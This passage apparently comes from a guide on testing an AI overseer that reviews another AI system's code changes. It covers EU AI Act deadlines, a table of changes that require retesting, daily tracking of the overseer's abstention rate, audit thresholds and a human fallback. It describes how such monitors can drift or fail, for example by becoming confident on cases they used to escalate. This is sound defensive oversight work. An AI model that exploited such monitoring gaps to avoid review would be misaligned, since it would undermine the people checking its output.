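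The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A company planning to rely on the later dates should confirm them in the amended text in the EU's Official Journal. A code-review overseer isn't normally a high-risk system, so the fictional company's test would be voluntary.

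### When to test again

A pass applies to one overseer, one kind of work and one group of reviewers. The written test should list the changes that invalidate a pass and what the developer must then repeat.

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new overseer model, prompt or setting | The whole test, after setting a new threshold |
| A new version of the AI system under review | The whole test, on outputs from the new version |
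| A new task | The whole test, with labels from that task |
| A changed abstention rate | An extra audit of accepted verdicts, then the whole test if errors have risen |
| New reviewers | Planted flaws and seeded cases for the new people, and a check of their speed |

A new version of the system under review may make mistakes that the old test cases don't contain. This is easy to overlook because the overseer hasn't changed. Review stages based on patient counts have the same problem. If Nolla updated its model after patient 600, physicians would see only a sample of the new version's prescriptions unless the update restarted the first stage.

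The abstention rate is useful because the developer can track it every day without labels. The fictional overseer now abstains on 35% of changes, or about 350 in a week of 1,000. If the underlying rate stays the same, the weekly count will usually fall between 320 and 380, and will fall outside 305 to 395 only about once in 400 weeks. A count above or below that wider range should trigger an audit. A high count may mean that the work has become harder, while a low one may mean that it has become easier or that the overseer has become confident about cases it used to escalate.

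The daily audits have to continue even when the abstention rate is steady, because other things may have changed. If the true error rate were 5%, the company's limit, 100 audits would find ten or more errors less than 3% of the time. Ten errors are therefore a good reason to stop accepting verdicts and repeat the test.

While the overseer is suspended, all 200 changes a day need human review. The engineers can review only 90, so under the company's fallback the other 110 have to wait.
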